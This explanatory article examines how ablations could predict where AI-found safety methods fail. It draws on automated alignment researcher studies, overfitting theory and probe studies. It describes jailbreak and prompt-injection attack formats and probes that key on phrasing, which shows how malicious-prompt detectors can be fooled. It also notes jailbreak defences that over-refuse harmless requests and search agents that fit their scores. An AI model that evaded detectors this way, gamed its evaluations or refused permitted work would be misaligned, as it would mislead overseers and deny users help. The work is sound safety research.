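# Using Ablations to Predict Where AI-Found Safety Methods Will Fail

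## AI-found safety methods and the two ways to read their failures

AI-found safety methods are techniques that an AI agent or automated search proposed and tuned to make AI models safer. They can be training recipes, detectors that flag bad behaviour, or defences against attacks. Human researchers still choose the problem and decide how to score attempts, and the agent tries one method after another to raise the score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two large studies of this kind in 2026 and calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

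Safety methods found by AI agents can score far above what human researchers reached on the same problem, but some stop working on a dataset, model or attack that was not used in the search. The method may never have solved the problem and only fitted the material the agent tuned it on. Or it may solve the problem, but only under a condition that the new setting lacks. One proposal for telling these explanations apart starts with ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a method, or one feature of its inputs, holds the rest fixed and measures the change. If ablations show what a method needs, they might also show where it will fail before anyone tests it there.

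### How an agent searches for a method

The search is a loop of proposing, training, scoring and revising. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes it in the most detail. Each agent starts from a briefing that defines the behaviour to fix, names the benchmarks (test sets with a fixed way of scoring) and gives the model's current score on each. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier research, looks at what the other agents have tried, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on its top choice before it has any results. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the outputs of a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model and passes it to an evaluator, which returns the scores. The agent's result is posted to a shared forum, where other agents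 can read it and extend the code, and the next round begins.

The agent never sees the test questions, but it does see a score for each benchmark and a total, which is enough to guide its search. The datasets, models and attacks behind those scores form the method's development set. A held-out domain is a dataset, model or attack type that played no part in the search. New questions from the same source are a close held-out domain, while a distant one differs in kind, as computer code differs from chat.

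### The weak-to-strong study

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on a small-scale version of this problem. A weak teacher model labels training examples for a stronger student model, and some of the labels are wrong. The task is to get the student to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with roughly half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with roughly four billion.

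The score is called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the student's result after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the ceiling is 80 per cent, and the student trained with the new method gets 75 per cent. The score is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The gap between teacher and ceiling matters when comparing domains. If the teacher gets 60 per cent and the ceiling is 64 per cent, one percentage point of accuracy moves the score by 0.25.

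Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. They developed their methods on chat data, where the student judges which of two replies people would prefer. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods.

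In the terms used here, 0.97 is a development-set score, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues call the chat test data held-out, and part of it did come from different datasets than the training examples, but they concede that the unlimited submissions made it in effect a validation set, meaning data that guides the search. The real held-out domains were two other tasks, checking mathematical solutions and checking computer programs. The researchers tried two of the chat methods on these tasks, allowing themselves to retune numerical settings but not to add or remove components.

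### The ten-failures study

The study by Chen and colleagues came out in August 2026, at first under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covers ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, each tested on a different small open-weight model. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for methods for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. The number of methods ranged from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. Methods were scored on three to five development benchmarks, and one further benchmark was hidden from the agents.

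| Alignment failure | Behaviour to reduce | Target model | What is new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | New dataset, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial wrapper | Phi-4-mini | Unseen family of jailbreaks and a different grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | An agent that uses tools |
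| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | Unseen games from a development benchmark |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | New incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
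| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | A regulation absent from the search (GDPR) |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | Reward against ethics in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions |

For each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the available improvement that a method achieves:

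headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained target model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. On one hallucination benchmark the baseline was 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.75 would close (0.75 − 0.577) / (1 − 0.577) = 0.41, or 41 per cent, of the headroom. A negative value means training made the model worse. The formula has the same form as performance gap recovered but uses different end points, so 0.9 on one scale is not equivalent to 90 per cent on the other.

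The agents maximise the geometric mean of these values, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Values of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.60 give about 0.50. If the last value were 0, the geometric mean would be 0, although an ordinary average would still be 0.30. A method therefore has to improve every development benchmark to score above 0. It also has to pass a check on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, but this check is fairly loose. Chen and colleagues estimate that it misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

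The researchers require the held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks but come from a different distribution, through new scenarios, a new domain or a new task format. They treat a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because its instructions tell it to as two different problems, so a fix for one need not carry over to the other. With these rules, they set the limits of what each method should be able to do before testing it.

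The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. Chen and colleagues went on to use the same benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to examine further so, as they acknowledge, the benchmarks were no longer held out for that choice. They then tested the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals, and with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour.

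### Why a high score may not carry over

Overfitting is success that comes from peculiarities of the development set and not from the problem the method is meant to solve. A long search invites it because every score carries a little information about the development set, and the agent uses that information to choose its next attempt. After 150 rounds the best method is the one that suited those particular questions, models and attacks most closely, whether for good reasons or accidental ones. (Its score also owes something to luck, since it is the highest of many noisy measurements.)

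The standard theory puts a number on the worst case. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state it as follows. Suppose that a search could end at any of M models and that the validation set has n examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true error rates of all M models differ by no more than

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The benchmarks in the ten-failures study average around 200 examples. With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.6 percentage points for one model fixed in advance and 14.7 points for 150 such models. With 5,000 examples, the bound for 150 models falls to 2.9 points. The bound is looser for an adaptive search, because M must count every model the agent could have reached under any sequence of scores, which is far more than the number it tried.

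Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents for machine-learning research, argues that using one validation set both to search and to pick the winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain probably overstates the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test.

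Bertran and colleagues found much less overfitting. Their agents ran for up to several hundred iterations on eight datasets, and results on the validation data stayed close to results on unseen data. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Validation results were then more than 10 per cent better than results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The researchers suggest that overfitting was otherwise rare because successful strategies are usually simple. A fresh agent could mostly reproduce them from a description of only 32 tokens (word fragments), which has little room for details of the validation set.

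*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark paper on agents that operate computers, reports the opposite result. A coding agent used results from six models to look for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

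One withheld model is weak evidence, but the size of the development set explains much of the contrast. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for every task, while the coding agent had six models. Anthropic's searches look less safe by this measure. Each relied on a single target model or a single teacher-student pair, so for transfer to other models, the development set had a size of one. The reassuring result is also limited to new examples of the same kind, because Bertran and colleagues drew their unseen data from the same source as the validation data. A method can pass that test while relying on a quirk that runs through the whole source.

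### What a drop on a distant domain can mean

It is reasonable to read a drop on close held-out data as overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, defines overfitting to the feedback as the amount by which a method's improvement on the validation split exceeds its improvement on the test split. On a distant domain, this reading is no longer reliable because both the domain and the examples have changed, so either could explain the drop.

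Suppose an agent develops a jailbreak filter using a development set in which every attack adds a string of garbled characters to a harmful request. The filter blocks nearly all of these attacks but misses most attacks that wrap the request in a role-play. It may have memorised features of the particular strings in the development set, and would then miss garbled text from any other source. Or it may recognise garbled text in general but have no way to catch role-play attacks. In that second case, "the attack contains garbled text" would be a dependency, a condition that must hold in a domain for the method to work there. The dependency sets a scope limit, a boundary within which the method works, and anyone can check whether a new case falls inside it.

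Both accounts fit the same drop in score, but they call for different decisions. A filter with a known scope limit is still useful alongside another defence that handles role-play, whereas one that memorised its development set should not be trusted even against garbled attacks. Anthropic's results are also open to both readings. One of the two methods that Wen and colleagues tried on new tasks worked on mathematics but failed on code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the agents tend to exploit opportunities unique to the models and datasets they work with, which could equally describe overfitting or a scope limit.

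### The argument in four premises

The proposal to settle the matter by ablation rests on four claims:

1. Ablations reveal a method's dependencies.
2. Those dependencies predict in which domains the method will fail.
3. A failure that the dependencies predicted indicates a scope limit.
4. A failure that no dependency explains indicates overfitting.

To apply the procedure to the filter, a researcher would replace the garbled strings with readable text and leave the requests unchanged. If the filter no longer reacts, the researcher infers that it depends on garbled text and writes down two predictions before testing them: the filter will miss role-play attacks, and it will catch garbled strings from a different attack program. If both predictions hold, the failure on role-play looks like a scope limit. If the filter also misses the new garbled strings, its dependency on garbled text does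 not explain that failure, and the researcher would naturally suspect overfitting.

The timing of an explanation matters a lot, because some difference between domains could explain almost any failure afterwards, and an explanation chosen after seeing the result has not been tested. The ten-failures study already has part of the process needed to record predictions in advance, since Chen and colleagues freeze each method's short paper before training. Their sample paper even includes an expectation that the method will transfer to unseen questions. However, while each paper must include the motivation, the training objective and the data, it need not include a prediction of where the method should fail.

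## What an ablation shows about a method's dependencies

An ablation measures how much removing part of a method changes its score. Using that change to infer a dependency, which is a claim about where the method will work, is harder than premise 1 suggests. The score may barely change when an important part is missing, because something else does the same job. It may also collapse because removing the part disrupted everything around it.

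### Four kinds of ablation

Overlap Density, one of the methods found in the weak-to-strong study, is a convenient example because it has several parts that can be removed separately. It tries to select training examples on which the weak teacher's labels can be trusted. Wen and colleagues describe it as scoring each example on four signals: whether a simple classifier can predict the label from the strong model's embedding (the model's internal representation of the text as a list of numbers), whether similar texts have the same label, how many similar texts there are, and whether the teacher was moderately sure. The student trains on the top-scoring half, balanced between the two classes. This recovered 0.75 of the performance gap on chat data. The ablations that follow are hypothetical.

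A researcher could delete the selection step and train the student on all the examples. If the score falls, the step was helping, but it is unclear how, because the student now trains on worse labels, twice as many examples, and a different class balance.

Shuffling the scores among the examples of each class removes that ambiguity. The student still trains on a balanced half of the data, but the half is now random, so any drop in performance must come from losing the information in the scores. The same approach works for most signals. For example, a random direction of equal length can replace the direction used to steer a model.

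An ablation can change the data instead of the method. For example, a researcher could rearrange the teacher's mistakes so that they cluster among similar texts. Neighbouring texts would then share wrong labels, and the method would select those labels with confidence. If the method fails on this data but works when the same number of mistakes are scattered, it needs the mistakes to be scattered. Tests on cleaned or paraphrased datasets are also ablations of this kind.

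The researcher could also swap in a different student model. A drop would show that something about the original student mattered, but two models differ in size, training data and much else, so the result wouldn't identify which property mattered.

### Removing a part before or after training

Some parts of a method exist only during training, so the researcher has to retrain without them to test them. If a part remains in the finished detector or network, the researcher can also switch it off while the system runs. Switching it off shows whether the finished system uses it, while retraining shows whether training could have reached the same result without it.

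Removing part of a trained method can give a different result from retraining the method without that part. Consider a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the values the model computes internally), that reads ten layers and puts nearly all its weight on one of them. Blanking that layer ruins the probe, but a new probe trained on the other nine might do just as well as the original, because neighbouring layers carry much the same information. In that case, the task doesn't require the layer, even though the first probe depended on it.

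Other parts, by contrast, affect training but are absent from the finished model. Another method from the weak-to-strong study trains the student first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, and then on all of them. Nobody can switch off the first phase in the finished student, but retraining without it might lower the score.

Which ablation is more relevant depends on whether the method will be retrained in the new domain. If a company runs a finished detector on new traffic, the detector cannot learn a substitute for a missing signal, so removing the signal at run time is the better test. Wen and colleagues moved recipes to mathematics and code and trained again there, so retraining after the removal matches their case more closely.

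### Helpful parts and necessary conditions

Suppose deleting the neighbour signal lowers Overlap Density's score by 0.10 on chat data. This result gives no reason to expect failure on code rather than on mathematics, since the method can compute the signal in both. Predicting where the method will fail requires a claim that may hold in some domains but not others, such as "texts with similar embeddings usually deserve the same label". A researcher can check this claim on a small labelled sample of code before training anything.

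To find the condition that makes a part helpful, the researcher has to guess what the part supplies, vary that in the data while keeping the method intact, and check whether the score changes with it. Testing several levels is better because it can give a rough threshold as well as a direction. If the method works when 80 per cent of neighbours deserve the same label and fails at 60 per cent, the researcher can use a rough threshold between those values when considering the next domain.

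Some useful parts don't depend on a condition like this. One of the agents' methods averages 16 training runs with different random seeds. Dropping 15 of them would probably hurt performance a little in every domain, so the result wouldn't help predict where the method will fail. A part can also look useless because the score doesn't measure what it does. The winning deception method in the ten-failures study includes examples that teach the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions. Deleting them might produce a model that ignores its users' instructions without changing the deception score.

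### Redundant parts

Suppose a method scores 0.80, and a researcher removes two of its parts, A and B, in every combination:

| | B kept | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A kept | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| A removed | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Removing A lowers the score by 0.02, and removing B lowers it by 0.01. If these effects added up, removing both would leave a score of 0.77. The actual score is 0.50, so 0.27 of the loss appears only when both are removed. The method therefore works with either part but fails when both are missing.

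Someone who removes one part at a time sees only the two small losses and would probably dismiss them as noise. If the scores are accuracies on 200 test examples, each has a standard error of about 0.03, which is far smaller than the 0.30 loss from removing both parts.

Testing every combination is called a factorial design, and each added part doubles the number of runs, so ten parts need 1,024. Removing the parts singly and in pairs takes 56 runs, including one of the full method. That is manageable when a run takes half an hour, but it would miss a job that three parts share.

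Even the full table doesn't identify the condition the method depends on. A and B might use different properties of the data, in which case the method should still work in a domain that lacks only one of those properties. Or they might use the same property in two ways. In Overlap Density, the simple classifier and the neighbour comparison both rely on labels lining up with embeddings, so both would fail in a domain where labels and embeddings don't line up. Distinguishing these cases requires editing the data.

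### Compensation inside networks

Trained networks can hide a dependency in much the same way, even when no one designed a backup. This matters for AI-found methods because about a quarter of the 1,601 methods in the ten-failures study steer or edit a model's activations.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts. Without retraining the model, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer (a stage that moves information between words) with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and other layers that normally suppress that answer suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost support for the answer. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a part may be important even if removing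 it does little. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation across several model families, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks much like the one in the invented table. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 favours "Mary" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads (subunits of an attention layer) help produce that name, but removing them changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

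Gong and colleagues also prove that single removals can miss a backup, because a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can give identical results in every measurement of individual parts in the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first and then see which of the others have become more important. This ranked a real backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that left the main heads in place.

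In a newer account, no dormant components switch on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether statements are true or false. One or two neurons carried about half of the judgement. Many later units opposed this main signal even in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Of the 81 later units they could test, 68 responded linearly to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. The evidence comes mostly from one task, although seven of ten heads tested in the GPT-2 name task behaved the same way.

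Whether a component is a counterweight or a backup matters for predicting failure. Suppose A adds 10 to the support for an answer and B, a counterweight, subtracts 7 in response. Removing A then lowers support by only 3, but B has not replaced the information A carried, as a real backup would. Removing B alone should distinguish the two cases, because support rises by 7 if B is a counterweight and stays the same if B is a dormant backup.

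### Damage from the removal itself

Ablations can also exaggerate how much a method depends on a part. Setting a neuron to zero can add a new signal instead of just removing the old one, because zero may be a value the neuron never normally takes. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to 5 would erase the distinction, but setting it to 0 puts it five times as far below the midpoint as a false statement does, so the rest of the network receives something like "extremely false" every time. Ahmad and colleagues show that the usual replacements (zero, an average, or a value from another input) all add signals of this sort that the researcher didn't choose.

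*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its natural range, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature by up to 15. Some of these departures are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) proposes ways to detect the ones that mislead. It also points to two ways to limit the distortion: taking replacement values from real inputs, and choosing values that disturb the network least. The measured effect also depends on the choice of score, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on an image model, notes in its review of earlier work.

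Deleting the garbled string from a jailbreak prompt also shortens the prompt, and a filter might react to the length. It is better to replace the string with readable text of equal length.

A second safeguard is to remove something else that does equal damage and compare the results. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of attention heads for the 16 whose removal came closest to the damage done by removing the real trio. With these removed instead, the known backups ranked above other heads only 40 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The backups had responded to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

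### The sycophancy decomposition

In the ten-failures study, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the ingredients of the successful sycophancy methods by repeating the search on Qwen3.5-2B under three sets of restrictions. All three allowed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses word by word. The first allowed only public datasets, used verbatim. The second let the agents build data however they liked, including from the target model's own outputs. The third kept this freedom and added a KL term.

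KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

If a teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.18. It is zero when they agree. The teacher is a frozen copy of the target model. In a typical recipe, the copy gets a question on its own, the model in training gets the same question with the user's opinion attached, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies only one next word at each step, whereas the KL term supplies the teacher's probability for every possible next word. Agents can also apply the term on ordinary prompts to stop the model from drifting.

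The unrestricted agents often also steered the teacher, a frozen copy of the model. They looked for a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy and pushed the teacher's activations the opposite way, so that the student learned from a less sycophantic version of itself. Steering appeared in 74 per cent of the unrestricted methods, including the winner.

| What the agents could use | Peak headroom closed | After 150 methods | Feedback benchmark | AITA benchmark |
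|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 26.4% | 23.3% | 67.7% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning plus KL term, free data | 18.7% | 16.5% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning, free data | 4.5% | 2.9% | 37.0% | 1.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data, and that most of the gain comes from the KL term. They present this as a case study of one failure on one model, with one run per condition.

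Each restriction also started a new search, whereas a usual ablation would have removed the steering from the winning method and retrained it. The scores therefore reflect both the value of an ingredient and how well the agents happened to search without it. In the bottom two rows, for example, agents with free data finished at 4.5 per cent, even though they could also have used the public datasets and so had the 6.0 per cent method available to them.

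Other searches on the same failure show how much the results depend on luck. Agents that had a stored literature review but no internet access reached 29.4 per cent, and agents that could only train methods an AI judge considered surprising reached 34 per cent. Neither restriction made new kinds of method available, so the unrestricted search must have missed better methods. Chen and colleagues say that in their tests of the research setup, scores varied more between repeats of the same condition than between different conditions, which differed by as much as 12 points.

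Even so, the main contrast is probably real. After roughly 150 methods, the six sycophancy searches that allowed a KL term had reached between 16.5 and 34 per cent, while the two limited to plain fine-tuning had reached 2.9 and 6.0 per cent. If the limit made no difference, the chance of those two ranking last of the eight would be 1 in 28. The extra benefit of steering is much less certain, because one search that allowed it reached only 17.1 per cent.

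Much of the contrast comes from the scoring formula. Plain fine-tuning worked moderately well on the feedback benchmark and hardly at all on AITA, which comes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The unrestricted winner's score on these two benchmarks alone is about seven times that of fine-tuning with free data under the geometric mean, but less than three times under an ordinary average.

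The decomposition identifies a component that helps, but not the conditions under which it helps. One plausible condition is that the frozen copy must be less sycophantic than the model in training, either because the copy doesn't see the user's opinion or because steering has reduced its sycophancy. If a model flatters people without any prompting, training it on an unsteered frozen copy would teach it little. A researcher could test this by replacing the steering direction with a random one, or by measuring how sycophantic the frozen copy is in each new domain.

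Chen and colleagues scored the restricted runs only on development benchmarks, so the ingredients that raised those scores may not be the ones that help elsewhere. The Petri audit gives some reason to worry about this, since the 34 per cent method did worse there than the unrestricted winner and was barely safer than the untrained model.

### Ablations that the agents run themselves

Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search and had removed most of the ineffective parts by the end. This makes the methods simpler, but the agents judged each part by its effect on the development score, which cannot reveal whether a part depends on a condition that holds throughout the development set.

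The method that worked on mathematics but failed on code relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, as Wen and colleagues explained afterwards. These are the student's answers before any training on the task, and they are much weaker on code. An ablation on chat data could have shown that the predictions helped, but not how accurate they had to be, unless an agent had made them worse in steps.

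Pruning by development score can even create a dependency. An agent working from the invented table might drop A because doing so lowers the score by only 0.02, to 0.78. The pruned method relies entirely on B, so it will fail in a domain where B's signal is useless but A's would have kept the original method working.

Ablations miss more of a method's dependencies when the development set is less varied. Chen and colleagues ran one prompt-injection search on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, where the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom. On two benchmarks from the Tensor Trust dataset, it closed −11.9 and 2.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that the method had fitted one benchmark, but it closed 69.4 per cent on InjecAgent, which was also not used in the search. The method may depend on some condition that holds in Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent but not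 in Tensor Trust. No ablation scored only on Open Prompt Injection could reveal that dependency.

A narrow score can also reward the wrong part of a method. When Chen and colleagues ran jailbreak searches on one benchmark at a time, the methods they rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom on HarmBench, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6 per cent. An agent running ablations against that score alone would keep whatever made the model refuse more, and could not detect that the model was refusing harmless requests until someone added some to the test.

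## Methods that depend on dataset artifacts or attack formats

A researcher has to edit the data to find a pattern that runs through an entire dataset, because removing parts of the method will not reveal it. Dataset artifacts and attack formats are especially likely to mislead a safety method. A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how someone built the dataset and correlates with the labels without being the property of interest. For example, if every harmful request in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is a command, a detector can score perfectly by looking for question marks. An attack format, such as a role-play or a line hidden in an email, is the form in which a harmful request or injected instruction arrives, as distinct from its content.

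Two edits to a harmful prompt can test for either dependency. If the suspected pattern is the question form, the first edit changes "How do I make a bomb?" to "How do I make bread?", which removes the harm but keeps the pattern. The second changes it to "Tell me how to make a bomb", which removes the pattern but keeps the harm. A detector that responds to harm should flag only the second edited prompt, while one that responds to questions should flag only the first.

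### Probes that recognise phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that flag malicious requests to a language model. People designed these probes, so the study is evidence about the ablation technique, not about AI-found methods. Each probe classifies a prompt as malicious or harmless from the model's internal state at the prompt's last token. The researchers trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data was consistently above 98 per cent.

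They then tried the probes on datasets that had played no part in training. These probes had learned from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two malicious datasets. The results for two of the seven models are typical:

| Model | Malicious training set | Accuracy on same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
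| Gemma-3-4b-it | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so a score of 0.4 per cent means the probe classified nearly everything as harmless, which also explains why the results on Dolly look respectable. Part of the collapse could come from a badly placed cut-off. The probe may still score malicious prompts higher than harmless ones, with both below the level that triggers a flag, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

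Wang and colleagues write that the collapse led them to suspect the probes had learned superficial patterns, and they designed the remaining experiments to test that explanation.

They first tested naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short phrases. These scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original datasets, mostly above 95. They had stated beforehand that a probe that detected harm itself should do much better than word counts. But no probe could do much better than 95 per cent, so the comparison shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the datasets, not that the probes rely on it.

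In the next experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good probe should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. For Gemma-3-4b-it, with AdvBench as the malicious dataset and Alpaca as the harmless one, accuracy fell from 99.0 to 24.4 per cent, meaning the probe still flagged about 76 per cent of the cleaned prompts. Across three models and eight pairs of datasets, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8 and 37 per cent.

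The paper's account of this test is confusing. According to the caption above these results, the probes keep high accuracy on cleaned prompts, but the reported accuracy is not high. The stated expectation that a probe that recognizes harm would do much worse on the cleaned prompts is also backwards, because such a probe would correctly classify them as harmless. The results make sense only if the probes kept reacting to the sentence structure.

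Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. This time the expectation was the right way round: if the probes depended on phrasing, accuracy should recover. It rose to 82.7 per cent for Gemma-3-4b-it on AdvBench and to between 90.5 and 100 per cent in the other five cases. In terms of how often the Gemma probe flagged a prompt, the experiments fill three of four cells:

| | AdvBench phrasing | New phrasing |
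|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 75.6% | 17.3% |

Removing the harm lowered the rate by about 23 points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 58, so phrasing seems to matter more than content.

The empty cell matters because these probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. Paraphrasing may have helped only because it made the prompts unfamiliar. If the probe also classifies harmful requests as harmless after the same rewording, it depends on AdvBench's phrasing and will miss harmful requests worded differently. The earlier failures on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest it would, but those datasets differ from the training data in topic as well as phrasing.

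A final test used questions from the XSTest dataset that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them, which suggests that the probes also depend on trigger words. The paper gives no advance prediction for this test.

The cleaning step may be flawed. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts are strange English. Strangeness alone probably doesn't explain the flags, because the probes often passed unfamiliar text. A more serious worry is that some cleaned prompts might still be harmful, and the paper describes no check for this. The researchers asked three of the language models directly whether prompts from two malicious and two harmless datasets were malicious, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time.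 The researchers could easily have asked the same question about the cleaned prompts.

The models' direct answers also show that the information needed to recognise harm was available inside them. The probe could separate its two training datasets without using that information, because the datasets differed in so many other ways. Changing the type of classifier or reading a different layer made little difference.

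Given these dependencies, the probes should miss harmful requests whose wording differs from the training set, and raise false alarms on harmless requests that share its wording or contain trigger words. The worst results in the first table may have a more specific cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could learn that questions are malicious and commands are harmless, and would then classify most of AdvBench as harmless. This explanation came after the results, but rewriting AdvBench's commands as questions would test it. Wang and colleagues did not use their findings to predict failures on further datasets.

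### Patterns that identify the source dataset

A probe with more varied training data has fewer artifacts to rely on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, trains probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The main ablation removes one dataset from training, retrains the probe and tests it on the removed dataset. Fomin measures the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the score cut-off for flagging a prompt.

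For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was missing from training. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. These losses are real but far less severe than the near-total failures in Wang and colleagues' study. The wider training data and the use of AUC, which doesn't penalize a misplaced cut-off, probably both contributed to the better results, but the two studies differ too much to say which mattered more.

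Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 per cent of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main evaluation (after a merger of two) are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so in those eleven, recognising the dataset is enough to know the label. Recognising the dataset isn't the only cause of the drop, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

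To find the features responsible, Fomin compares each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after each dataset is gone:

retention = the smallest value, over all removed datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without one dataset, and 0.2 without another. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, so nearly all its influence comes from the second dataset. Fomin calls a feature a "shortcut" if its retention is very low or negative, and finds that shortcuts make up 28 to 44 per cent of the most influential features.

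Some of these features may be useful but can be learned from only one dataset. If only one dataset contains instructions hidden in tool outputs, a feature that detects them will lose its weight without that dataset, even though it detects a real attack. Someone has to look at what the feature responds to in order to tell an attack format from an artifact. The difference matters less at first for predicting failure, because in both cases the probe is at risk wherever the training data included nothing like that dataset.

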